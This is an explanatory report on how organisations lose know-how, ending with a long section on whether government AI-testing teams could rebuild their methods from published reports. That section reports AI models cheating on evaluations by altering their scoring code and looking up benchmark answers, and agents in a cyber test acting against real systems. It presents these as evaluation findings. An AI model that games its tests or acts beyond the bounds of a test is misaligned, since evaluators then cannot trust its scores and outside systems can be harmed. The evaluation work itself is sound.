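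Strikes give some idea of the effect of disuse alone, because most of the workforce stops work and later returns. According to Clement, costs on the MD-80 and L-1011 aircraft rose slightly just before and after strikes, then quickly returned to their usual levels. But supervisors and managers had filled in for the strikers on the production line, so the companies still had people who knew the work, whereas a dissolved team often loses its managers too.

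### When a co-inventor dies

To isolate the effect of losing people, researchers study departures that had nothing to do with how the work was going. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) uses early deaths to measure team-specific capital, the productive value that exists only while particular people work together. For example, two inventors may know how to divide a problem between them or how to read each other's half-finished notes, and neither can use that knowledge with somebody else.

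"Team-Specific Capital and Innovation" linked American patent records to tax records for 1996 to 2012 and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. It matched each with a living inventor who had the same year of birth and the same number of patent applications. It then compared 14,150 people who had shared a patent with one of the dead inventors and 13,350 who had shared one with a living match. The two groups' earnings and patents had followed similar paths before the deaths.

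Eight years after an inventor's death, the surviving co-inventors were earning about 4 percent less than they otherwise would have, or roughly $7,000 a year. Their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15 percent lower. The loss built up gradually because inventing something and filing for a patent typically takes more than a year, and earlier joint work continued to produce results for a while. The decline came sooner in fields where patenting was quicker.

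People at the dead inventor's firm who had never shared a patent with that person had no measurable loss. Some did slightly better, perhaps because a promotion or some resources became available. Jaravel and colleagues made this comparison in firms with fewer than 2,000 employees, where disruption should have been easiest to see. They also found that the loss was about the same size when one inventor in a pair worked for a university and the other for a company, so it did not come from the disruption of a shared workplace.

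The survivors lost more if they had worked with the dead inventor for longer, more recently, or on a larger share of their patents. Much of the decline was in joint patents, though the survivors' other patenting also fell. Survivors lost most when the dead inventor had been a high earner, and the death of someone in a lower earnings bracket had no significant effect. But the loss was still large among people who earned similar amounts, so dependence on a few stars does not explain the average loss.

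The results are better explained by partnerships gaining value as people work together than by successful partners suiting each other from the start. A government that replaces a team with equally able strangers should therefore expect them to need time to work together as well as the old team did, even if they are all already experts in the subject.

Losing a whole team at once should cause a considerably larger loss than the 15 percent, because each survivor lost one collaborator and usually kept the others, and at least half had shared only a single patent with the person who died. Corporate bankruptcies are a closer comparison because they break up groups of living people. Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that American inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents after a bankruptcy, although moving to a new firm together limited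 the damage.

### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

Evidence on larger losses comes from Nazi Germany, where the government dismissed scientists from the universities after taking power in 1933, most of them because they were Jewish. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938 to see what happened to those who remained. According to Jaravel and colleagues, Waldinger's later version of this research found that losing a co-author of average quality cut a scientist's publication record by 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. Losing colleagues at the same university had no such effect. The pattern is much the same as among the American inventors, although conditions in Germany were far harsher.

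Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing that destroyed university buildings during the Second World War. The losses of people and of buildings both varied widely between science departments. Waldinger treated both as outside shocks, unrelated to how well a department was already doing.

A department that lost 10 percent of its scientists saw its output fall by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varies), and it stayed lower in the long run. A 10 percent loss of facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that fall did not last. Waldinger told Clarivate, a research data company, that the dismissals "effectively killed departments". Clarivate reports that the loss of people still affected departments fifty years later.

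Departments suffered for a long time, even though the remaining scientists were unharmed by losing colleagues who were not their co-authors, because a department's output includes the work of everyone it employs. That output falls when people leave and recovers only if the department replaces them with people as good. Waldinger found that losing star scientists did much more damage because they are key to attracting other good scientists.

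The German evidence supports the view that buildings were easier to replace than people, even after a war, but it does not mean that a government should always protect salaries before equipment. Ten percent of the staff and 10 percent of the buildings may have been worth very different amounts. Scientists in the 1930s also depended less on expensive equipment than many do now, and a team that tests AI models cannot do much without computing power.

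### A team whose output nobody can count

A government team that tests AI models can't compare the labour in successive evaluations the way Lockheed could with airliners, because the evaluations differ in subject, difficulty and purpose. A short evaluation of one chemical risk might take more skill than a long one on a familiar subject. An increase from 300 hours on one report to 400 on the next would not show that the team was forgetting anything. Any monthly rate of forgetting given for such a team is therefore a figure from shipyards or aircraft factories.

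Research on government staff has to use other methods, such as case studies. *Tolerated Organizational Forgetting in the U.S. Air Force* (Lee, 2024) used one to examine the loss of knowledge among the service's civilian employees. Case studies can show which knowledge was lost and what people did without it, but they do not give a rate of forgetting that other offices could use.

A constant rate of forgetting would suit a small team badly. Benkard suggests that a constant rate can be justified if a company loses the same share of its employees every month and those who leave have average experience. If 4 percent leave each month, λ, the share of experience kept from one month to the next, is 0.96. This is a reasonable approximation for a factory with thousands of workers, but 4 percent of a ten-person team is less than half a person. Nobody may leave such a team for six months, and then three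 people may go at once. If they have average experience, λ is 1 for each of the first six months and 0.7 for the seventh.

When a government dissolves the whole team, it retains almost nothing that only the team's members knew (λ for that month is close to zero), so the date of the closure matters far more than any gradual rate of decay. The slower rates from industry are relevant afterwards to the former staff, who will get out of practice if they move to unrelated work. A government that hopes to rehire them therefore has a better chance of recovering their skills after six months than after five years.

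Averages are also less useful when each person has a different job. If three people leave a team of ten, they might all have done the same work, or they might be the only chemist, the only person who could train a model further for a test, and the manager who recruited them both. Waldinger's finding about stars suggests that losing the manager could do harm for years, because people the manager would have recruited never join.

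Measures of quality may reveal losses that a count of finished work would miss. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* covers 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer and provides evidence that forgetting affected the projects' gains. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Employee Turnover Costs More Than You Think* describes research by Ken Moon and colleagues that linked worker turnover to product reliability, even in a factory where much of the work needed little skill.

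A fall in quality is harder to notice in AI testing than in manufacturing. A supplier's faulty part eventually fails in somebody's car, but low scores from testers who have become worse at eliciting a model's capabilities will look like good news. A steady flow of publications would not be reassuring either, at least in the first year or so, because some of the reports that appear after experts leave will, like the inventors' patents, come from work they did before they left.

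Benkard suggested, without testing the idea, that forgetting matters most where work is labour-intensive, individuals do most of the learning, and many of them leave. In AI testing, individuals probably do most of the learning, and an office that is breaking up certainly loses many of them. Whether the work is labour-intensive is less clear, because software can run a test thousands of times but people still have to design it and judge the results.

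Testers also work on a product that changes much faster than an airliner. If Lockheed's workers could use only about 70 percent of their experience on a slightly different fuselage, testers' experience of one generation of AI models may be of limited use with the next, and tests go out of date too. Some of what a dissolved team knew would therefore have lost its value within a few years even if everyone had stayed. But a team that stays together also learns about each new AI model, which is the q(t) added every month in the forgetting model. For a dissolved team q(t) is zero, and because AI changes so quickly, this missed learning could soon matter more than the knowledge lost when the team dissolved.

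## How do retirements, reorganisations and closures differ in what they destroy?

Ten retirements spread over ten years remove as many people as the closure of a ten-person team, but the closure destroys more knowledge. After each retirement, nine colleagues remain who know roughly what the leaver did and can show a newcomer, whereas a closure leaves nobody in the office who can. A reorganisation, such as a merger or a move to another city, usually does less damage than a closure but more than retirements, because the office continues with some of its staff.

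The table shows the usual pattern, though any one case may depart from it.

| | Retirement | Reorganisation | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Often a year or more, but less under an early retirement scheme | Usually some months | Anything from no notice to several months |
| Who goes first | The longest-serving staff | People who cannot or will not move | Nearly everyone at once |
| Overlap with successors | Possible, if the office hires early | Partial, through the staff who stay | Rare, unless another office takes over the work |
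| Files | Stay where colleagues use them | Move, or end up divided between offices | Go into an archive, if anyone keeps them |
| Routines | Continue | Continue where enough people know them or the law requires them | Stop |

When staff leave gradually, they can pass on what they remember to each new arrival, but when a whole team leaves at once, nobody is left to teach its replacements. Futurum Careers' *How and why do governments forget?* (2023) reports that researchers at an early stage of their work expect this difference. It is also common sense, but it depends on successors arriving early enough to learn from the people they replace. The nuclear weapons designers thought a newcomer needed five years to become useful, so a month's overlap would have passed on little of what they knew.

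Retirement can do as much harm as closure if nobody is learning the work. Production of Fogbank had stopped, so the older staff had nothing to train younger staff on before they retired.

### Why governments forget

Institutional memory is what an organisation can still find and use from its own past, in files, routines and people. Pollitt (2000), in *Institutional Amnesia*, argued that public bodies were losing it even as computers let them store far more information. An office may never record what it did, lose the record, be unable to find it quickly, or have it available but not think to look.

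Pollitt, a scholar of public management, blamed the loss of knowledge on four changes. Governments restructured more often. They moved their records from paper to computers, and then from one software system to another. Fewer officials expected to spend their whole career in public service, and managers following fashionable methods treated the past as irrelevant. Britain's National Health Service went through five major restructurings between 1982 and 1998. One new hospital chief executive proudly told Pollitt about removing all but one of the existing directors within 18 months.

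A senior European Commission official told Pollitt that the Commission had plenty of archived evaluations of past programmes, but staff had no time to read them and some did not know they existed. Britain's telecommunications regulator had such high turnover and poor records that its outside consultants were sometimes the best substitute for institutional memory. A Canadian official, describing rapid staff changes and early retirements, said that "some of the grey matter of the public service has disappeared".

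These examples make the argument plausible but do not show how common the problem is. Pollitt admitted that nobody had done the research needed to estimate its extent, and that organisations had always reorganised and lost papers.

The political scientist Alastair Stark later collected more systematic evidence, summarised in ANZSOG's *Why government agencies forget* (2019). Stark studied what governments remembered of four public inquiries into disasters: floods in England, an earthquake in New Zealand, bushfires in Australia and the SARS outbreak in Ontario. In 100 interviews, ministers and officials most often blamed forgetting on staff turnover and restructuring. Departments at the centre of government, where ambitious officials move on quickly, forgot fastest. Expert agencies remembered best, because specialists stayed to develop their expertise and the agencies treated preserving memory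 as part of their job.

That finding is reassuring about expert teams in normal times. But a team that retains knowledge well because its specialists stay for years may be badly prepared to lose them at the same time.

Stark (2024), in *Institutional Amnesia in Government*, points out that files and procedures hold only some of a government's memory. Staff also tell one another stories about why the office works as it does, and outside organisations remember things that officials have forgotten. When the stories disappear, people keep following procedures without knowing the reasons for them, as did the engineers who tested the B61 bomb against an obsolete requirement.

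*Singular Memory or Institutional Memories?* (Corbett, Grube and colleagues, 2017) contrasts "static" memory, which a department keeps in its files, with "dynamic" memory, which people create by discussing documents and their own recollections. Dynamic memory is a shared story that changes as people learn more about how a policy turned out. The paper is based on 40 interviews about four policies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. One was the compulsory installation of smart electricity meters in Victoria, Australia. The state's auditor-general criticised it heavily, and the audit became part of a story of failure that officials in other states used as a lesson in what not to do.

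Closing a team may destroy more than the sum of what its members knew if they also corrected and completed one another's memories. *Memory and Institutional Amnesia in Government* (2026), a book by Stark, Corbett and four colleagues, similarly emphasises relationships and shared meanings in explaining how governments forget.

Stories are a risky way to preserve technical details, however. Rodney Scott, who worked with Corbett on the study, told Futurum Careers that stories do not necessarily convey exactly what happened. A story about why a policy failed may still be useful if its details change in the retelling, but a machine's settings must be recorded exactly. A technical team needs written records of such details and people who can explain which of them matter.

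Routines can help an office retain knowledge when individuals leave. A New Zealand manager told Corbett and colleagues that solid processes could outlast particular people "so long as everybody doesn't change at once". Two American research agencies came close to a complete change of staff in 2019.

### The move to Kansas City

In August 2018 the US Agriculture Secretary announced a plan to move two agencies out of Washington. The Economic Research Service (ERS) employs mostly economists, who study farming, food and the rural economy. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) awards research and education grants. In June 2019 the Secretary chose Kansas City, about a thousand miles away, and staff had until 30 September to decide whether to move or leave.

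According to GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022), ERS started the 2019 fiscal year with 273 permanent full-time staff and lost about 121 during the year, while NIFA started with 288 and lost about 157. By July 2020 each had about 150. Both had recovered most of their numbers by September 2021, but with much less experienced staff.

| | ERS, 2018 | ERS, 2021 | NIFA, 2018 | NIFA, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
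| Permanent full-time staff in September | 273 | 246 | 288 | 246 |
| Share with more than two years at the agency | 84% | 34% | 82% | 21% |
| Approximate number with more than two years | 229 | 84 | 236 | 52 |

ERS published fewer research reports and journal articles in fiscal 2019 and 2020. Government Executive (2023) reports that the number fell by half between fiscal 2018 and 2020. Managers gave priority to outlook reports because the law requires them, so the number of those reports held steady.

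At NIFA, the median time to process and fund a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235. The agency also lost seven of its eight budget staff in one year. By the end of March 2020, it had made no payments from that year's capacity grants, which support agricultural universities and their partners. In earlier years, between a third and all of these grants had received a first payment by then. Most of the money arrived about two months late, and budget staff from another agency had to help.

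The 2019 fiscal year ended on the day the relocation took effect, so that year's departures and fall in publications happened before the agencies left Washington. Staff can start looking for other jobs as soon as a government announces a reorganisation, so people leave during the time available for a handover.

Output then recovered. In fiscal 2021 ERS issued about as many research reports as it had annually in the few years before the move, and NIFA processed competitive grants faster than in any of the previous five years. Most of the people doing this work were new.

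The 50 percent fall in ERS publications is weak evidence of lost knowledge. ERS had about 45 percent fewer staff in July 2020 than in September 2018, which alone could explain most of the fall. The pandemic also disrupted the second half of fiscal 2020.

ERS had some advantages that Y-12 lacked when it restarted Fogbank production. Universities train economists, so the agency could recruit people who already knew the general methods. It also kept dozens of experienced staff, partly because the department had planned to leave 76 of the agency's 329 positions in the Washington area. These people could tell newcomers how the agency worked.

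There may still be a loss that the figures don't measure. GAO counted reports and measured how long grants took, but did not judge whether the new economists' research was as good or whether the new staff chose grants as well. Lost experience should also be easiest to replace in routine work. *Organizational Memory and Snap Back Performance in Public Agencies* notes that research on staff turnover has concentrated on frequent, routine tasks, and instead examines organisational memory in rare and extraordinary ones. An agency could publish its usual number of reports and still have nobody who remembered how to respond to a sudden collapse in farm prices.

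The department estimated in its briefing papers that 65 to 75 percent of ERS employees would leave if the agency moved out of the Washington area. Yet the economic analysis that justified the move assumed that nobody would leave because of it. The analysis therefore gave no value to the knowledge that departing staff would take with them, which helped make the savings look larger.

### What a closed office leaves behind

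The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is a much clearer case of documents surviving after a skill is lost. Congress created it in 1972 to advise it on science and technology, and ended its funding in 1995. By then OTA had produced about 750 reports and other studies, on subjects from the effects of nuclear war to the accuracy of lie detectors. Anyone can still read the reports online in public archives.

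When the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed, its way of producing reports ended. For each major study, its staff brought together a panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the subject, who often disagreed. The panel advised on the work and criticised drafts, but the staff wrote the report and did not need the panel to reach a consensus. The reports usually set out several options for Congress instead of recommending one. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw the office.

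Another office could copy this procedure from a written description, but it would have more trouble copying the judgement involved. The published reports list each panel's members but contain little about how the staff chose a balanced group, which objections they took seriously, or how they worded an awkward finding so that both parties would keep reading. Much of this was transactional knowledge that the staff had built up over many studies.

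Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could fund the office again. The new staff would have the law and the old reports, but after more than thirty years few of the original staff would still be working. Congress regained a similar service seven years after OTA closed, when GAO, an auditing agency, began a trial of technology assessments in 2002. GAO had to develop its own way of doing the work.

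Even well-kept files may be of little use soon after a closure. In 2011 the British government disbanded a team of policy experts at the Department of Health. Kathy Melling, who worked in the team, spent the last weeks finishing work and archiving the team's material (Allott, 2025). A smaller team was due to continue the work, but nobody arranged a formal handover. On the last evening Melling sent colleagues across government a personal email address.

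Within weeks the new officials wrote to ask for help. They knew almost nothing about the policy, seemed to be repeating work from scratch, and could not find the digital files that Melling's team had left. Melling visited them several times, unpaid, and believes that all the work would otherwise have been lost. This is one former official's account and may overstate the team's importance, but the archive alone was evidently not enough, since the new officials had to ask for help.

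The closure of the Zero Carbon Hub, a British body funded jointly by government and industry, destroyed relatively little know-how. The Hub worked on making new homes carbon neutral until the government abandoned the policy in 2015. Corbett and colleagues report that money went towards keeping its publications online. Its managing director, technical director and other senior staff formed a new company and continued much of the same work together. However, most of the know-how that survived was now outside government, so officials could benefit from it only if they knew whom to ask.

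### The childhood lead team

In March 2025, inspectors were finding dangerous lead dust in Milwaukee's schools, and the city's health department had been consulting specialists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The city's health commissioner, Mike Totoraitis, told Wisconsin Watch (2025) that the specialists had confirmed the department's concerns about the test results and recommended closing schools. The city had originally avoided closures because it did not want to disrupt lessons.

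The city needed this advice because its experience was mostly with lead in homes. Totoraitis told Michigan Public (2025) that investigating more than 140 school buildings was "a huge pivot". On 26 March the city asked the CDC to send a team to help with the investigation, screening and data.

The federal health department then dismissed the CDC's entire childhood lead team as part of a wider restructuring. On 3 April the CDC refused Milwaukee's request for help. According to Totoraitis, the agency no longer had any experts on childhood lead poisoning. In FOX6 News' *MPS lead crisis; CDC denies Milwaukee's request for help due to layoffs*, Totoraitis said the city had no contacts left there on the subject. Milwaukee turned to local measures instead (WPR, 2025).

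This closure harmed an outside user almost immediately, whereas OTA's old reports remained useful for years. Congress could reread a finished study, but Milwaukee wanted specialists to look at its schools and test results and advise it on what to do next. It also wanted extra people to carry out tests, so some of the harm came from a shortage of staff rather than the loss of rare knowledge.

The government soon began to reverse the decision. On the day of the refusal, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. suggested that the programme might return, according to CNN reporting carried by KION. Kennedy later told a Senate hearing that a team from the programme was in Milwaukee. Urban Milwaukee's *Baldwin, Reed Demand Written Answers from RFK, Jr* reports that the city denied this and that two senators asked in writing how the department would run the programme without its staff.

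By June 2025 the department was rehiring former lead experts, according to *When a lead poisoning crisis coincided with federal staffing cuts, kids suffered*, an article by Glavinskas for the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund. The experts learned they would work for a planned new agency, the Administration for a Healthy America, instead of the CDC. The new agency might not be based in Atlanta, where the CDC is and many of the experts live.

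These specialists probably lost little of their skill in two months away from work. If most of them came back and worked together again, the government probably recovered most of the team's know-how, though too late to help with Milwaukee's request. A move away from Atlanta could undo some of that recovery by giving them a reason to leave, as the move to Kansas City did for staff at ERS and NIFA.

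### Can forgetting be useful?

Stark argues that governments also need some forgetting. New staff who do not know how an office has always worked may find a better way. Officials who move between departments learn more about government as a whole. After a serious failure, staff may also need to put the past behind them before they can start again.

Reformers have reason to want old habits to disappear, because staff who keep the old routine alongside the new one may adopt the reform only partly and argue about which routine to follow. Stark also cites a 1984 theory that a little turnover improves an organisation's performance, by bringing in new ideas and replacing weak staff, while a lot harms it.

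Some of these benefits depend on how people leave. An official who transfers to another department brings useful experience there, so the government as a whole may gain, but it gains no such benefit when someone retires or is dismissed. A closure removes good habits along with bad ones, and obsolete rules can remain in the files after the people who knew to ignore them have gone.

Stark, Gajural and colleagues, in *Institutional Amnesia and Public Administration*, tested the idea with 1,608 survey responses and 75 interviews from the public services of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. They found that forgetting led officials to recycle old ideas and waste effort relearning how to find information, but sometimes created better conditions for tackling old problems. This gives Stark's argument some support, although officials' accounts cannot show whether public services improved as a result.

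Akhtari and colleagues measured results directly in a study of Brazilian schools. When a new party wins a mayoral election in Brazil, it often replaces municipal staff, including headmasters and teachers. In slides from 2018, the researchers noted that this turnover could help by breaking up an entrenched bureaucracy, or do harm through the loss of general skills and knowledge specific to the organisation.

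*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares municipalities where the governing party narrowly lost with those where it narrowly won. Chance plays a large part in very close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Where the party changed, more staff were new and test scores in municipal schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. Schools that the municipality did not run showed no such effect, so a general local cause, such as a weak economy, is unlikely to explain the difference. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos, 2023) reproduces the main results.

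This is good causal evidence that political turnover can harm a public service. Scores fell slightly, but any benefit from new people and ideas evidently did not outweigh the harm.

Lost knowledge is only one possible reason for the fall. A new mayor may choose staff for loyalty, and those staff may be worse teachers or managers than the people they replace. The new party may also change school policies or budgets. In *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, Akhtari and colleagues found that the municipal workforce grew after a change of party, so the newcomers were not just replacing people who had left.

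Some of the disruption may come from the losing side. Toral found in *Turnover* that Brazilian mayors who lost elections dismissed temporary employees and hired more civil servants before leaving office, and that healthcare services declined in the same period. Toral studied clinics, not schools, but the finding shows that a change of party can harm services before the new government replaces anyone.

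To isolate the loss of knowledge, researchers would need to compare experienced staff with equally able newcomers with the same policies and resources. The study of inventors who died young came closer, because a co-inventor's death does not bring in a new government with its own policies and appointments.

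## Can AI testing methods be repeated from published reports?

If a government dissolved its AI testing team and hired a new one two years later, the new staff would probably start with the old team's published reports. They could usually learn from these which model the team tested, on what tasks, and how well it scored. They would have more trouble finding out what the team tried before settling on its method, or why it believed the score. How much the reports leave out varies from one step of an evaluation to the next.

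### Choosing a threat and building tasks

Testers usually name the risk they chose to test and briefly explain why. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by eight countries and the European Commission, all members of an international network of AI safety institutes. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The group chose fraud partly because criminals were already using AI to write phishing emails, and leaks because AI assistants were starting to handle personal data. A newcomer can follow this reasoning but cannot learn from it how to choose the next risk, because that choice depends on what models have recently become able to do.

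Tasks are easier to document. Seah and colleagues list the public collections their tasks came from and explain how they adapted them. They tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task, but some of the tasks had been written for chatbots, so they changed questions that began "how can I do this" into instructions to do it. The testers wrote imitation tools so that an agent could not cause real harm, and they defined a pass for each type of task. For example, an agent passed if it refused to help with fraud but failed if it refused a harmless request.

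A successor could reuse most of that. But testers often keep tasks on the most dangerous subjects secret, as with the American chemistry questions. A new team without access would have to write its own, and would need experts to judge whether each question was relevant to a real threat and hard enough to be worth asking.

### Getting the model to do its best

An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, returns the results and prompts it to continue. Reports usually identify the scaffold, which a successor needs to know because scores can depend heavily on it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33 percent of a set of programming tasks with light elicitation and 62.2 percent with more. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how far each could break into a corporate network. According to The Next Web's *A cheap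 piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the model in 15th place matched the leader once the firm gave it better supporting software.

A scaffold can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings on the same tasks matched across different scaffolds, with higher values meaning a closer match. The value was 0.852 on one benchmark (a standard set of tasks) and only 0.151 on another, although the second figure is very uncertain.

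Smaller settings also affect results, and their effects differ between models. In the cybersecurity part of the joint exercise, testers gave two models 79 puzzles from a benchmark called Intercode, with ten attempts at each. When they raised the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score fell by about 39 percent, while the other model was less sensitive. Asking the first model to reason step by step lowered its success rate from 67.5 to 62 percent, although this is a common way to improve models' answers.

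Reports are more likely to include the final settings than the ones that testers tried and rejected. Knowledge of the rejected settings is relational tacit knowledge, and testers could easily record it in a log. A new team could also rediscover much of it by following the advice of Seah and colleagues, who recommend trying different settings on a few representative tasks before each full evaluation. The team would still have to decide when to stop looking for a better setting, and no published procedure can guarantee that it has found the best one.

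### Setting a computing budget

Testers also limit how much work a model can do, usually by capping the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) studied the effect of these limits by testing up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits far above the usual ones. On a difficult mathematics benchmark, for example, they allowed 10 million tokens per attempt instead of 1 million.

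Larger budgets substantially improved scores in several subjects, including cybersecurity and mathematics. Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, so a team that kept its old limit could miss much of the progress between generations. Scores also depended on whether a model could submit more than one answer and, on some benchmarks, on whether testers told it that an answer was wrong.

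Published reports did not always include the budget in a usable form. Two of the benchmarks limited time or the number of turns, but not tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate equivalent token limits from their own runs. They had the expertise and computing power to do this, but a new team might not.

Even when a report clearly states its token limit, a successor team that copies it can set the limit too low for newer models. In the joint exercise, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, so 2.5 million seemed sufficient. Later in 2026, a more capable model used a median of 73.1 million tokens per run on UK AISI's hardest cyber test. The lasting advice from the exercise is to use a comparable model to find the point at which more tokens stop helping, and to set the limit above that point.

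### Reading transcripts

The Intercode tests alone produced 790 transcripts for each model, far more than a small team can read closely. Testers therefore use other AI models or simple keyword searches to look for signs of trouble, and then check some of the transcripts by hand.

This work can reveal that a task was broken. One Intercode puzzle referred to a file by the wrong name, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Another required a file from the internet that the models failed to download, although a person could get it with an ordinary web browser. A keyword search found signs of this kind of fault in 40 percent of one model's failures and 13 percent of the other's. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway, and a more capable model might have worked around the faults, but someone who saw only the scores would have attributed all of the failures to the models.

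Mistakes can also raise scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an AI search of its logs found that one scaffold had leaked test data to the models, so the results were thrown out. It was an official scaffold supplied with the benchmark, so a successor who carefully followed the published method would have repeated the error.

Testers can describe part of this work exactly. In the joint exercise, "repetitive action" meant using the same tool with the same inputs at least three times in a row. One model did this in 28.9 percent of attempts and the other in 12.4 percent. A new team could copy the definition and write a program to count these repetitions. But the team would need more experience to tell whether a model repeated an action because it had failed to find another approach or because the testers' software had stopped responding.

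### Written guidance on cheating

In late 2025, the US office wrote down much of what it had learned about transcripts. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, announced the work, which used an AI tool the office had built to search its old transcripts for cheating. The office defined cheating as any solution the evaluator had not intended, even if the model broke no explicit rule. NIST also reports that METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, saw models alter the code that scored them, and that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked the website that hosted many of the answers, the models' performance fell by about 15 percent.

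To find cases of cheating, CAISI, as the office was then called, suggests starting with AI reviewers that flag too much, then having people check the results and refine the instructions. The reviewers did better when given the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. Cases on which several reviewers disagreed helped staff find unclear rules.

The office wrote some of those unclear rules itself. On one cybersecurity benchmark, it had told models not to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw. Staff realised that human researchers would normally download the software's source code to study it, so they rewrote the rule to allow this while still forbidding models to read other people's analyses of the flaw. A successor who has both versions and the reason for the change can avoid repeating the mistake.

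The guidance also describes how staff discovered that they had been running SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a setting, and staff learned of the difference from transcripts that the others had posted. Like the notebooks from Rocky Flats, transcripts are closer to what people did than a finished report is. The office now recommends that benchmark designers state what models may use, and that testers publish transcripts from at least a representative sample of tasks if they can. Testers who must keep transcripts secret can still publish their settings and explain how they reviewed the transcripts.

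Guidance cannot settle every choice in advance. Internet access makes some cyber tests more realistic, but it also lets models look up answers or act outside the test. The US office decided to run coding tests offline and to let models in cyber tests install software and visit approved websites. UK AISI had given agents internet access in a cyber test to match what a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real systems. UK AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring it introduced before resuming them. Successors would inherit both offices' rules but would still have to judge when a test justified an exception.

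CAISI still lists guidelines for "informative and reproducible" evaluations among its staff's tasks. That work is especially valuable while the people who made the original mistakes are available to explain them.

### Comparing models with people

An AI system's score is more informative if testers know how skilled people would do on the same tasks. Reports can include the number of people and the time they took, but it is partly a matter of judgement whether those people were skilled enough or tried hard enough. The comparison is also becoming expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

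People also check the grading. In the Farsi part of the joint exercise, two AI judges disagreed with human graders in 22 and 27 percent of cases. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, which covers a later exercise, attributes some inconsistency to differing opinions about a task and its context. Written grading rules can reduce such disagreements, but testers need to discuss difficult cases to find where the rules are unclear.

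Even correct scores can be misleading. On tasks involving sensitive information, one model appeared 8 percent safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that studied the results found that the model was worse in Farsi at using the tools it needed to carry out harmful instructions, not more cautious. The team expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language. An official who had only the scores might have concluded that Farsi speakers needed less protection.

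Testers sometimes need information that only the developer has. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its results for the model GPT-5 were not misleading. A successor team could reuse the checklist but would still need OpenAI to answer it.

### A worked example from UK AISI

UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026, with a longer technical report. The paper is useful for judging what a successor team could learn because it is recent and quite open about the test's weaknesses. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. It represents a company doing sensitive research, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

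According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. UK AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives more details from the technical report.

| What a successor would need | Stated, inferable or absent |
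|---|---|
| The models' goal, the main defences and what the models had at the start | Stated |
| The number of runs, and the median time, tokens and cost of a success | Stated |
| The main ways in which the test was unrealistic, such as having no security staff to respond | Stated |
| A sufficient token budget | Inferable: well over 73 million per run, since half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs used at least about that many |
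| The cost of repeating the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra | Inferable: roughly $2,000, from a median of $168 |
| The expertise needed to build the network | Inferable: a specialist security company helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its design |
| How much harder the test was than earlier ones | Absent: UK AISI could not put a precise number on it |
| Whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have succeeded with more time, more tokens or other prompts | Absent |
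| How well the models would have done from the intended starting point | Absent |

The last row is there because a network configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. In the next version, UK AISI plans to test models separately from outside the network and from a foothold inside it.

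Because UK AISI found the error and published it, a successor can allow for it. If nobody had noticed, a new team rebuilding the network from its design would have created a harder test than the one the models took. Newer models might then have scored worse, and the team could have concluded that they were less capable. The Fogbank engineers had a similar problem because the original makers did not know everything that made their process work. A design document describes the test a team meant to run, so a successor also needs the actual settings and transcripts.

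The results can also be misread. Some coverage claimed that a model had done in five hours what took people five months. Thesis9 points out that the five months were spent building the test, so they don't measure how long a human attacker would take.

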